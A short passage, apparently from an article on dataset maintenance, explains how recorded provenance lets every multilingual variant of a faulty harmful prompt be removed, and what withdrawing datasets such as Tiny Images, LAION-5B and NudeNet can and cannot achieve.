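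Other people's datasets may also contain the faulty item. Neuwinger and colleagues created up to 15 harmful variants of each source prompt in each language, so one bad prompt can lead to 660 variants across the 44 languages of their training data. They recorded the source of each variant, so it is possible to find and remove every variant of a bad prompt. Without these records, someone would have to search for translations and paraphrases in dozens of languages.

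Withdrawing a whole dataset doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded or stop the use of models trained on it. The makers of Tiny Images could only ask researchers to delete their copies, and copies of LAION-5B and NudeNet also remained after those datasets were withdrawn. A withdrawal notice should stay at the old address, give the reason without pointing to the harmful items, and state whether users have to delete their copies. For illegal images, it should also advise users to get legal help before they open or forward any files.
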